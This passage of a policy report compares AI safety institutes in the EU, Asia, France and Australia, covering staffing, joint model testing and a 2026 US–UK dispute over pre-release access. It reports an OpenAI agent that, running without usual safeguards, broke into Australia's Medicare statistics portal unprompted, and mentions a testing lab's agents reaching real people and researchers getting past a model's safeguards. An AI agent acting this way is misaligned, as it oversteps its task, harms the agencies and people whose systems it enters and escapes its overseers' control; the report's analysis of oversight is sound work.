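Oversight is weakest when a fault in a general model shows up in another company's product. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because the developer will not explain the model, it can ask the Office to obtain the information under Article 75. The Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also ask the Office to investigate a system that the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Britain has no comparable legal route between its sector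 regulators and AISI.

Article 70 is unusually specific about the expertise national authorities need. Their permanent staff must understand AI, data, data protection, cyber security, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. This list is rightly broader than the one for the scientific panel, because these staff will assess AI in workplaces and products.

However, many countries were late to set up the system. They had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact, but only eight had told the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing. The Commission accepts that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities enough resources. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives them more time to do so.

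### Staff and capacity

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. A European Commission overview puts the staff at more than 125 and lists technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds of hiring.

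Most of these people do not test or police models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 work on AI safety. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people combined, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If both counts are from about the same time, the enforcement staff are split almost equally between the two units.

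AISI has at least 100 technical staff and does not enforce any laws. The Office's evaluation unit has about a third as many people, and they will spend some of their time building cases that can withstand a challenge in court. Politis reports that policymakers and AI experts have questioned whether the Office has enough people for its growing workload.

Recruitment has been difficult, and Transformer blames the EU's bureaucracy. The posts advertised in 2026 came with one-year contracts, extendable to a total of six years, at pay grades fixed by the EU's staff rules. A frontier developer can raise its offer to a specialist much more freely than the Office can. Engineers on short contracts are also more likely to return to industry before a long investigation ends.

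Another criticism concerned the quality of the Office's staff. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argued that talent was the Office's main bottleneck, and that Britain and the United States had hired former researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. Abate's appointment as adviser in 2026 partly addresses this criticism, because Abate has worked on verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems, which is closer to the Office's task than general management experience.

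In reply to concerns about staff numbers, the Commission says it expects about 40 more posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, which would bring them to around 111. Virkkunen has also pointed to support from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, to which Anthropic offered access to Mythos. The Commission has sought contractors for technical work on AI safety, including tests of AI agents. When the Office finds that a company's AI system breaks the rules, it can recover the full cost of the investigation from that company.

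These additions are useful, but the Office will be without the new staff for at least the first months of enforcement. Contractors can run tests, but the Office needs enough experts of its own to judge the quality of those tests.

### Promoting AI and policing it

The Office also promotes the European AI industry. Other units in the same directorate work on innovation and on excellence in AI and robotics, and the Office has invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. The American centre has a similar double role but cannot impose fines.

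The Commission argues that the two tasks are compatible because people are more willing to use technology they trust. This argument is persuasive when the rules remove bad products at modest cost. It is less persuasive when evaluators want to restrict a promising European company's model, or when strict enforcement against American companies threatens a trade agreement. Separate units help keep the tasks apart, but their heads answer to the same leadership.

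The Act leaves the arrangement open to change. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the Office has enough powers and resources. In a second report, due a year later, it must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to correct any shortcomings in enforcement. Such an agency could keep the testers and enforcers together while separating both from the officials who promote the industry.

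## Institutes housed in existing agencies: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Australia

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Australia attached their institutes to existing organisations, which is cheaper and usually quicker than creating a new agency for AI, as the EU may one day do. AISI and the American centre are also part of larger bodies, but these five institutes are mostly small and rely heavily on their hosts for staff, equipment and contacts.

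| Country | Host | Start | Legal basis | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Government decision | About 30 staff in late 2025 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | Government designation | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned for 2025 |
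| France | Four public bodies under joint steering | January 2025 | Government decision | The members' own staff |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | Government decision | A$29.8 million over four years |

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's institute is mainly a secretariat. Its host agency already ran the national examinations for IT engineers and published cyber security advice. About ten ministries and government agencies, from the police to the foreign ministry, sit on the council that coordinates the institute's work. A body that has to keep so many ministries in agreement will find it easier to write guidance than to criticise a particular company's model, and the institute has mostly produced guidance. In September 2024 it published a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another on red-teaming. It has also set up working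 groups with companies on healthcare and robotics.

Japan's 2025 AI law, passed more than a year after the institute was founded, gave it no powers. The law set up a strategic headquarters under the Prime Minister and relies on requests and publicity, with no fines. A company that ignored the institute's guides would therefore not break any AI law. In late 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff and eventually increase it to about 200, the size of AISI. At that size, the institute would have to compete with AI companies for researchers, which its host has little experience of doing.

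South Korea put its institute in a state research laboratory, so it started out alongside engineers. At the launch, its director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would help Korean companies compete abroad. In late 2025, the institute tested a language model from the Korean company Kakao.

The AI Basic Act allows but does not require the science minister to run a safety institute, and it lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. A later minister could let the institute shrink, though redirecting it to an unrelated purpose would be harder.

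The same Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. The ministry enforces this duty and the institute gives technical advice, which is close to the separation of tester and regulator that some in Britain want. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), even for defying an order to correct a breach, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A fine that small would hardly affect a large developer, so the ministry depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it.

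### Singapore and France

Singapore chose as its institute a university centre that had been working on trustworthy digital technology since 2022. Universities can publish freely and hire researchers without civil service procedures, but they have less access to secret intelligence and to the officials who make decisions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media and writes much of the country's AI guidance, helps connect the centre to government. It co-funded the centre and works with it on testing.

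The institute specialises in how models behave in different languages and has led joint tests on this with other countries. The choice is sensible because Singapore has four official languages and American developers test their models most thoroughly in English. Hosting the institute at a university may be a weakness, because academics build careers on new methods, while a government also needs someone to repeat the same test on every new model.

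France's institute, INESIA, has no legal personality of its own. It is a federation of four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cyber security agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computing
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, steers the federation with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The secretariat is also ANSSI's parent body, so security probably carries more weight than it would if the four members were equal partners.

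The French design brought together attackers, measurement engineers and computer scientists without a recruitment campaign. It also has unusually direct links to regulation. Under France's plan for enforcing the EU's AI Act, ANSSI and PEReN are to provide technical expertise to the national authorities, and an LNE subsidiary already checks medical devices under EU law. INESIA's programme for 2026 and 2027 includes support for regulators and work on systemic risks and the reliability of AI.

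But each member of INESIA keeps its own management, budget and duties. If a serious cyber attack hits French hospitals, ANSSI will want its specialists back, and INESIA has few staff of its own to replace them. LNE also sells tests and certificates to companies, something AISI avoids doing.

### Australia's institute for existing regulators

Australia considered binding rules before it chose an institute. Ed Husic, then industry minister, consulted for a year and said in January 2025 that mandatory guidelines were nearly ready. His successor, Tim Ayres, announced the institute on 25 November 2025 and described it as building on that work. A week later the government released its National AI Plan. The governing Australian Labor Party's summary, also titled *National AI Plan*, lists the institute under the goal of keeping Australians safe, with A$29.9 million to set it up.

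The plan relied on general laws that already applied to AI. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and anti-discrimination laws as examples. Different regulators enforce these laws, and few of them have specialists who can analyse how a language model works. The institute was meant to give them that expertise.

Its role in enforcement was a little unclear at first. When the institute was announced, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law and would advise where the law needed updating. By February 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was telling ministers that the institute was not a compliance or enforcement body, had no statutory powers and would not advise the public (*Establishing the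 Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026).

The February briefing divides the institute into four teams:

| Team | Work |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | Follows new AI developments and the harms that AI causes in use |
| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | Tests advanced systems and does safety research |
| AI Risk Advisory | Advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies |
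| AI Regulatory Engagement | Handles requests from regulators and tracks what they do about known risks |

The last team, which handles engagement, has an unusual coordinating job that no single body in Britain does. If the testers found that a popular model often gave wrong doses when people asked about medicines in everyday language, the engagement team would pass the finding to the medicines regulator, which might have powers over a medical product built on the model. It would also pass the finding to the consumer regulator if a company had advertised the model as reliable. The team would then record whether either regulator had acted.

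However, the institute could not make a regulator act, and it has no legal right to ask the developer why the model gets doses wrong. Instead it relies on memorandums of understanding with the companies, much as AISI does.

### A wide remit and a small budget

The commentary site hey.paris reports that the institute's job advertisements covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control, influence campaigns and "broader systemic risks". The institute also studies how AI affects families, communities and businesses. Its remit is therefore wider than AISI's current one.

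Its budget is far smaller than AISI's. The department received A$29.8 million over the four years from 2025–26, slightly less than the announced figure, and will get A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The four-year sum averages A$7.45 million a year, about a sixteenth of AISI's estimated annual budget at roughly two Australian dollars to the pound. If a post costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 30 people, or seven or eight in each team, with nothing left for computing.

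So the institute has to choose carefully what to test. The commentator at hey.paris doubts the value of testing models in Australia, because the country imports them and would often test them after their release elsewhere, which would be "less prevention than documentation". That is a fair objection to repeating AISI's tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. The Australian institute made an agreement with AISI in May 2026, and an obvious use for the agreement is to borrow British findings of this kind.

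The objection is weaker for a body that serves regulators. A model may be on sale for a year before a hospital or a welfare office adopts it, so a test during that year can still prevent harm. The same commentator suggests asking how AI in government services handles Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. Testers in London or Washington are unlikely to study these questions, and answering them does not require access to an unreleased model.

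Most of the institute's published work so far comes from joint tests with other countries, including tests of AI agents for data leaks and fraud. Australian researchers did some of this work before the institute opened. The institute also sponsors an annual forum on AI safety and supports research on how several AI agents behave together.

### What a host department gives and takes

Ayres wanted the institute "in the heart of government here in Canberra", inside the minister's own department. This gave it a head start, because the department already had staff watching for AI risks and harms and working with institutes abroad when the government announced the institute. They planned to attend a Network meeting in San Diego nine days after the announcement, before the institute had any testers.

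The testers took longer to recruit. The department told ministers in November 2025 that recruiting staff and buying computer systems would take several months and would slow down over the summer holidays in December and January. It aimed to start testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026, just over five months after the announcement. Recruitment followed normal public service procedures, and purchases had to follow government rules on digital procurement, public money and security.

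Some of this delay is justified. Public service rules on conflicts of interest apply to every recruit, which matters because specialists in this field move between government and the companies they assess. Security checks on a testing laboratory are also useful, since AISI's agents reached real people through the internet in July 2026. The delay in hiring is harder to defend. Like AISI, the Australian institute pays public service salaries, and it could benefit from a similar exemption from open competition.

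The department's other aims are a larger concern. It is responsible for industry as well as AI safety, and the first of the National AI Plan's three goals is to attract investment and make Australia a leading destination for it. The second is to spread the benefits of AI, partly by encouraging organisations to adopt it. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, a branch that competes with an investment programme for money and a minister's time may get less of both.

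The institute's main channel to businesses and the public is the National AI Centre, which promotes "safe and responsible AI adoption". The department chose the centre because it already has the contacts and websites, and a small business is more likely to read its practical guidance than a technical report. But if the institute found that businesses should not yet adopt a certain kind of system, the centre would have to publish advice that conflicts with its main purpose. Giving the institute the right to publish evaluations under its own name, without the centre's editing, would solve most of this problem with few drawbacks.

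A statute might also protect the institute from its host. The commentator at hey.paris recommends one, citing the changes at the American centre as a warning. Such a law could guarantee a minimum budget. The government has promised money from 2029–30, which suggests that it means the institute to last, though any later budget could cancel that funding.

### The break-in at Medicare's statistics portal

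In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, Lexie White called it the first publicly disclosed case of an agent accessing a government website without a human telling it to.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and had assigned it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found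 no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The news took three months to reach the institute:

- **By 12 August**, up to 54 days after the break-in, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of billions of past runs.
- **On 10 September**, at least 29 days after that, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
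- **On 11 September**, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email in a daily check. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.
- **Nine days after the email**, the agency's warning had reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and the AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI was therefore responsible for about nine-tenths of the 92 days. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and accepted that it should have responded better.

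During the remaining nine days, Services Australia treated the email as a report of an ordinary software weakness, which in a narrow sense it was, and began to investigate and repair the portal. The case was important because nobody had told the agent to attack. The institute had teams for emerging risks, for testing agents and for taking in information from agencies. But it relies on other agencies to recognise when they need its advice, so none of these teams could help until someone at Services Australia realised that this was an AI incident.

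On 24 September the government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required it to work with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency), Services Australia and the institute. The institute therefore helped to examine a government response in which it had taken part. But it was also one of the few bodies in the country that could explain what OpenAI's agent had done, so excluding it would have made little sense.

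PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* supports this reading of the nine days. It found that the government had good, well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but they were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Because officials were unsure how new this one was, they did not consider its wider implications early on. The reviewers wanted information to move faster between the technical agencies and the Coordinator. They also found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method.

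### Why Australia now wants a regulator as well

The break-in exposed a gap in Australia's system of sector regulators, which supervise Australian organisations that use AI, such as banks, clinics and employers. No Australian organisation was using this agent. It belonged to OpenAI, an American company, which was running it for training and evaluation, and the damage was to a government website. Better advice to the regulators would not have given any of them control over what OpenAI did in its own laboratories.

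On 10 November 2026 Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, announced a separate regulator for AI safety. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), it will enforce safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties for them:

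1. Keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and reduce the major risks of their models.
3. Tell the government about cyber security incidents.
4. Allow independent assessment of their models.
5. Publish their safety and security frameworks and follow them.
6. Adapt as technology and standards change.

The government expects to bring in the legislation in 2027, and the regulator will be able to impose heavy penalties. Albanese also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

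In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had been obliged to report the break-in within 24 hours of recording it, the government would have known by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The company had not noticed the break-in during the weeks before that, and only the first duty, on security controls during development, could have shortened that time or prevented the break-in. This duty also goes further than the EU's rules on models.

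Enforcing it against a foreign company will be difficult. The regulator can threaten the company's business in Australia, but the evidence and the engineers will usually be abroad. The reviewers recommended encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, explicitly to increase the government's leverage. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI. That seems too strong, because the EU also regulates mostly American models, although its market is many times larger. The reviewers' recommendation could also weaken enforcement, since a government that has worked hard to attract a company's data centre may be slower to fine it.

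The institute's role in the new system is less settled. It could carry out the independent assessments, which would keep the tester separate from the regulator. But about 30 people could not assess every frontier model and still help the privacy, consumer and workplace regulators, who will need that help as much as before. The institute also now shares its coordinating role. In July the government created an Office of AI to coordinate AI policy and regulation across government, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). A regulator with a question about a model may soon have three bodies to consult, so it would be useful for the legislation to specify which one must answer.

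## How the institutes work together and compete for access

Few institutes have enough staff to test every important model, so they borrow methods and results from one another. They also want access to new models before launch, which only a handful of companies can give them. The institutes have cooperated fairly smoothly on methods. Cooperation on access has mostly been between Britain and the United States, and it broke down for several weeks in September 2026.

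### The Network and its members

In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The resulting group first met in San Francisco that November. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the statement but are not separate members.

In San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The new name also drops the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their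 own institutes. A practical advantage of the narrower purpose is that governments can agree on how to measure a model's ability to write malicious code without agreeing on how much of that ability is acceptable.

The two leading members still describe the Network's purpose differently. Narayan, speaking for Britain, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims are compatible as long as the members are discussing statistics, but would be harder to reconcile if the Network had to issue a joint warning about a new American model.

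China and India are both outside the Network, though India has some contact with it. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Network's members planned to meet at the summit and try out their methods on practical cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

China has less contact with the other institutes. It signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and in 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' institutes. But the American aim of countering authoritarian influence makes Chinese membership unlikely for now. Western institutes learn about Chinese models mainly by downloading them, as the US centre did with GLM-5.2. They can then find out what a finished model does,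 but not what its developer found in its own tests or plans to release next.

### Testing the same models

The Network has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare the testers' methods and secondarily to score the models.

In the first joint test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when asked to answer from a given text. They found that small differences in method, and in how they tuned the model for a task, could change the results. Two institutes could therefore honestly publish different scores for the same model.

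Singapore led the second exercise, on languages, in early 2025. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. These covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers tried to draw out bad answers about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and also tried "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grading.

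The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and so did the reliability of the automatic grader. If a model's safeguards were weaker in Kiswahili than in English, and the grader also missed more bad answers in Kiswahili, an institute that relied on the grader alone might conclude that the safeguards were equally good in both languages. Only a reviewer who reads Kiswahili could correct the mistake, which is a good reason for Kenya to be a member even though it has no large testing laboratory.

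The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led on cyber security. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because each tester also has to decide which tools an agent may use, how many steps it may take and what counts as success if it finishes only part of a task. The participants focused on these problems and drew few conclusions about the models.

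The first two exercises used open-weight models, which suit joint work because each institute can run its own copy without permission. The exercises therefore show little about whether ten institutes could test an unreleased model together in the few weeks before a launch, when the developer controls access and all the testers need help from the same engineers.

### What the members have agreed

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement about evaluations and five open questions. Most of the points are basic scientific practice. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them. The members also agreed that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures, as the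 Singapore-led exercise had suggested.

The open questions are more interesting because they concern decisions that institutes already make every week. By July, three members had each published a paper on one of these questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers.

| Open question | Paper by July 2026 |
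|---|---|
| Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the ability could cause harm? | None |
| What should testers do first when time and money are short? | France: start from the decision that the result will inform, and begin with light tests |
| What should testers publish, and what should they hold back? | Canada: publish as much as possible, but withhold details that would help an attacker |
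| How flexible should a standard report template be? | None |
| How should testers examine a whole system and not only the model inside it? | Singapore: identify the system's risks and build realistic test conditions |

The first question is close to the difference between hazard and risk. AISI works out how a model could lead to harm before it designs a test, but testers who use a public set of questions usually do not. Until the members settle this, one institute may report how capable a model is while another reports how dangerous it could be, and a minister may assume that both reports measure the same thing.

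The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators, including private firms that test AI for customers. It covers tests that a computer can grade and builds on draft guidance from NIST.

One of its rules concerns how to divide up the test questions. A model's score depends on the wording of the prompt and on various settings, so testers try several versions to find out what the model can really do. If they then report the best score on the same questions, part of it will be luck. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three separate sets:

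- **An exploratory set** of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, for trying things out by hand.
- **A tuning set** of about 70–80% of the questions, for choosing the prompt and settings.
- **An evaluation set** of about 20–30%, which testers leave untouched until the end and use only for the result they report.

With 200 questions, a tester might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. The rule removes one error but introduces another, because 46 questions give only a rough score. If the model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions in the final set, it would be about 3 points. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions available for exploration and tuning is usually what matters. A tester with a very large collection can put a bigger share into the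 final set.

Under the guidance, testers should also mark every model's answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. This deals with part of the problem from the first joint exercise, since two institutes that follow the rule and document their settings can at least find out why their scores differ.

The main limitation of the guidance is its narrow scope. It does not cover how to interpret results or write new tests, and it leaves out most of the evaluations that matter for severe harm, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next. So far, they have agreed in detail on the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first, but the results of these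 tests would seldom make a government worry about a launch.

### Britain and the United States

Much of the cooperation on unreleased models happens outside the Network, between pairs of institutes. The UK AI Security Institute announced research partnerships with France's Inria and with Canada's institute in 2024. Britain's agreement with the United States went furthest. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and let experts move between their institutes. The following month, the UK institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with its American counterpart.

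The two institutes then tested two models together before release. They reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. Each institute used some tests of its own. In the o1 evaluation, for example, the US institute set 40 public cyber security challenges. o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. AISI ran a separate set of cyber challenges, some of them private. The institutes published both sets of results in one report, so readers could compare the two approaches.

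These evaluations have ended, but technical cooperation continued after the change of American government. The Network's July guidance refers readers to a joint paper by the two institutes on how to analyse test logs, the full records of what a model did. The institutes can write a paper together, however, without anyone giving them an unreleased model.

### The first-access dispute of 2026

The dispute grew out of American worries about cyber attacks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations. The American government and AISI had tested them. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that these and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks many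 kinds of harmful behaviour.

Three days later the US government imposed its export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the method exposed only abilities that weaker models also had, but it still trained a new filter. The controls ended on 30 June.

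Anthropic also promised the American government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But AISI was still testing Anthropic's models that summer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 includes results from AISI's simulated networks.

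AISI's access then became uneven:

| Model | Released | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic had withheld from AISI. Anthropic had given similar American organisations access. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reported concern within the British government and at AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported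 the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI was still collaborating closely with the company.

Politico gave a broader explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report the next day. President Trump had met Burnham at the United Nations two days before the story appeared.

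#### The reasons given

An unnamed American official gave two reasons. The first was security, as the government wanted to make sure that American models were safe before companies shared them with partners. The second was that the developers were American, and the official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is useful to a defender only until an attacker has something similar, and each organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. AISI's containment failure in July was another reason for caution, although no American official is reported to have mentioned it. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If AISI finds a serious weakness in a common operating system, the repair protects both countries, so a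 delay leaves both exposed for longer.

The claim about policy is less convincing. AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and GPT-6 Astra in September. American testers may have finished with each model first, so the policy could have existed unnoticed, but then the British tests had caused no problem for the request to solve. The 30-day head start in the June executive order gives the request some basis, but the head start is voluntary and the order does not mention AISI.

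#### What the companies did

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, as AISI's director, de Zoete, acknowledged. The company declined to comment on the request. Since Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, either the White House made the request earlier than the public knew or Anthropic first held the model back for its own reasons. Anthropic's public statement mentions coordination with the government, which fits the first explanation better.

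OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. Kelly reported that AISI would not get the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is not clear whether it agreed to the request as a general rule or only for Sol and Luna.

Both companies had good reason to please the White House, which had shown in June that it could take a product off the market within a day. AISI could offer them free expert testing but no protection from an export ban.

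#### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. The September reports had not named Google DeepMind, so the request may have been wider than Politico knew.

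Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. By then, Anthropic's chosen American partners had been using the model for almost six weeks. A test at that point could still help Britain prepare its defences, but could no longer influence the launch.

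The terms of the reversal are unknown. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes it as permission for American developers to share models early without angering the administration. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Britain may have had to promise something in return, or American testers may still go first but with a shorter head start. The White House could withdraw its permission as quickly as it did in September.

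The order of testing matters because it affects how long a developer must wait to launch. If American agencies take the full 30 days and AISI then needs two weeks for a standard evaluation, the developer waits 44 days, instead of the 30 it would wait if both started together. A company racing its competitors will probably not accept the extra two weeks, so "America first" can easily mean that AISI tests after the launch or not at all. A rule that let AISI start at the same time, but required it to report any serious weakness in American systems to Washington immediately, would meet most of the security concern without the delay.

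### What institutes can tell one another

Even institutes on good terms cannot share everything with one another. Laws and contracts with developers restrict some sharing, and institutes also withhold information they judge would help an attacker.

Canada's paper for the Network deals with the last kind. It argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure" of sensitive details. It recommends that testers withhold successful jailbreaks and questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. One reason is that people could misuse them. Another is that a developer's next model may learn the questions from the internet during training, and a good score would then mean little. The Network's guidance also gives this second reason for keeping test questions private.

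Under American law, it is a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without authority, so the US centre generally needs a developer's consent before it can pass details of an unreleased model to Britain's AISI. The EU's AI Act also binds the Commission to confidentiality, though Article 78 allows it to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries that have signed suitable agreements. AISI is not a regulator, so it is doubtful whether the EU AI Office could use this provision to send it a company's documents. A British regulator could more easily qualify, which is a small argument for creating one.

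State secrets carry the tightest restrictions on sharing. Intelligence services normally share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without their consent, and Britain's Official Secrets Act protects information that another state has supplied in confidence. Four of the Network's members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have well-established channels for exchanging such information. The other six rely on narrower arrangements. Nuclear weapons design is even more restricted, although Britain and the United States have had a special agreement on it since 1958.

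In practice, this means that different things can travel different distances:

| Material | Who can usually have it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software and general methods | Anyone | Very little |
| Results for a model already on sale | Anyone, if the institute chooses to publish | Details that would help an attacker |
| Results for an unreleased model | Institutes that the developer has approved | Commercial confidentiality |
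| Private questions on weapons or cyber attacks | A few trusted institutes | Misuse, leaks into training data, secrecy law |
| The unreleased model itself | Institutes to which the developer gives access | The developer's consent and, at times, export controls |
| Classified findings | Close intelligence partners | Consent of the state that owns the information |

An institute can often share a conclusion when it cannot share the evidence. The US centre might tell the Kenyan government that a model gives dangerous help with biology, but withhold the test questions and the model's answers. Kenya would then have to decide how far to trust a result it could not examine.

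### Sharing the work or repeating it

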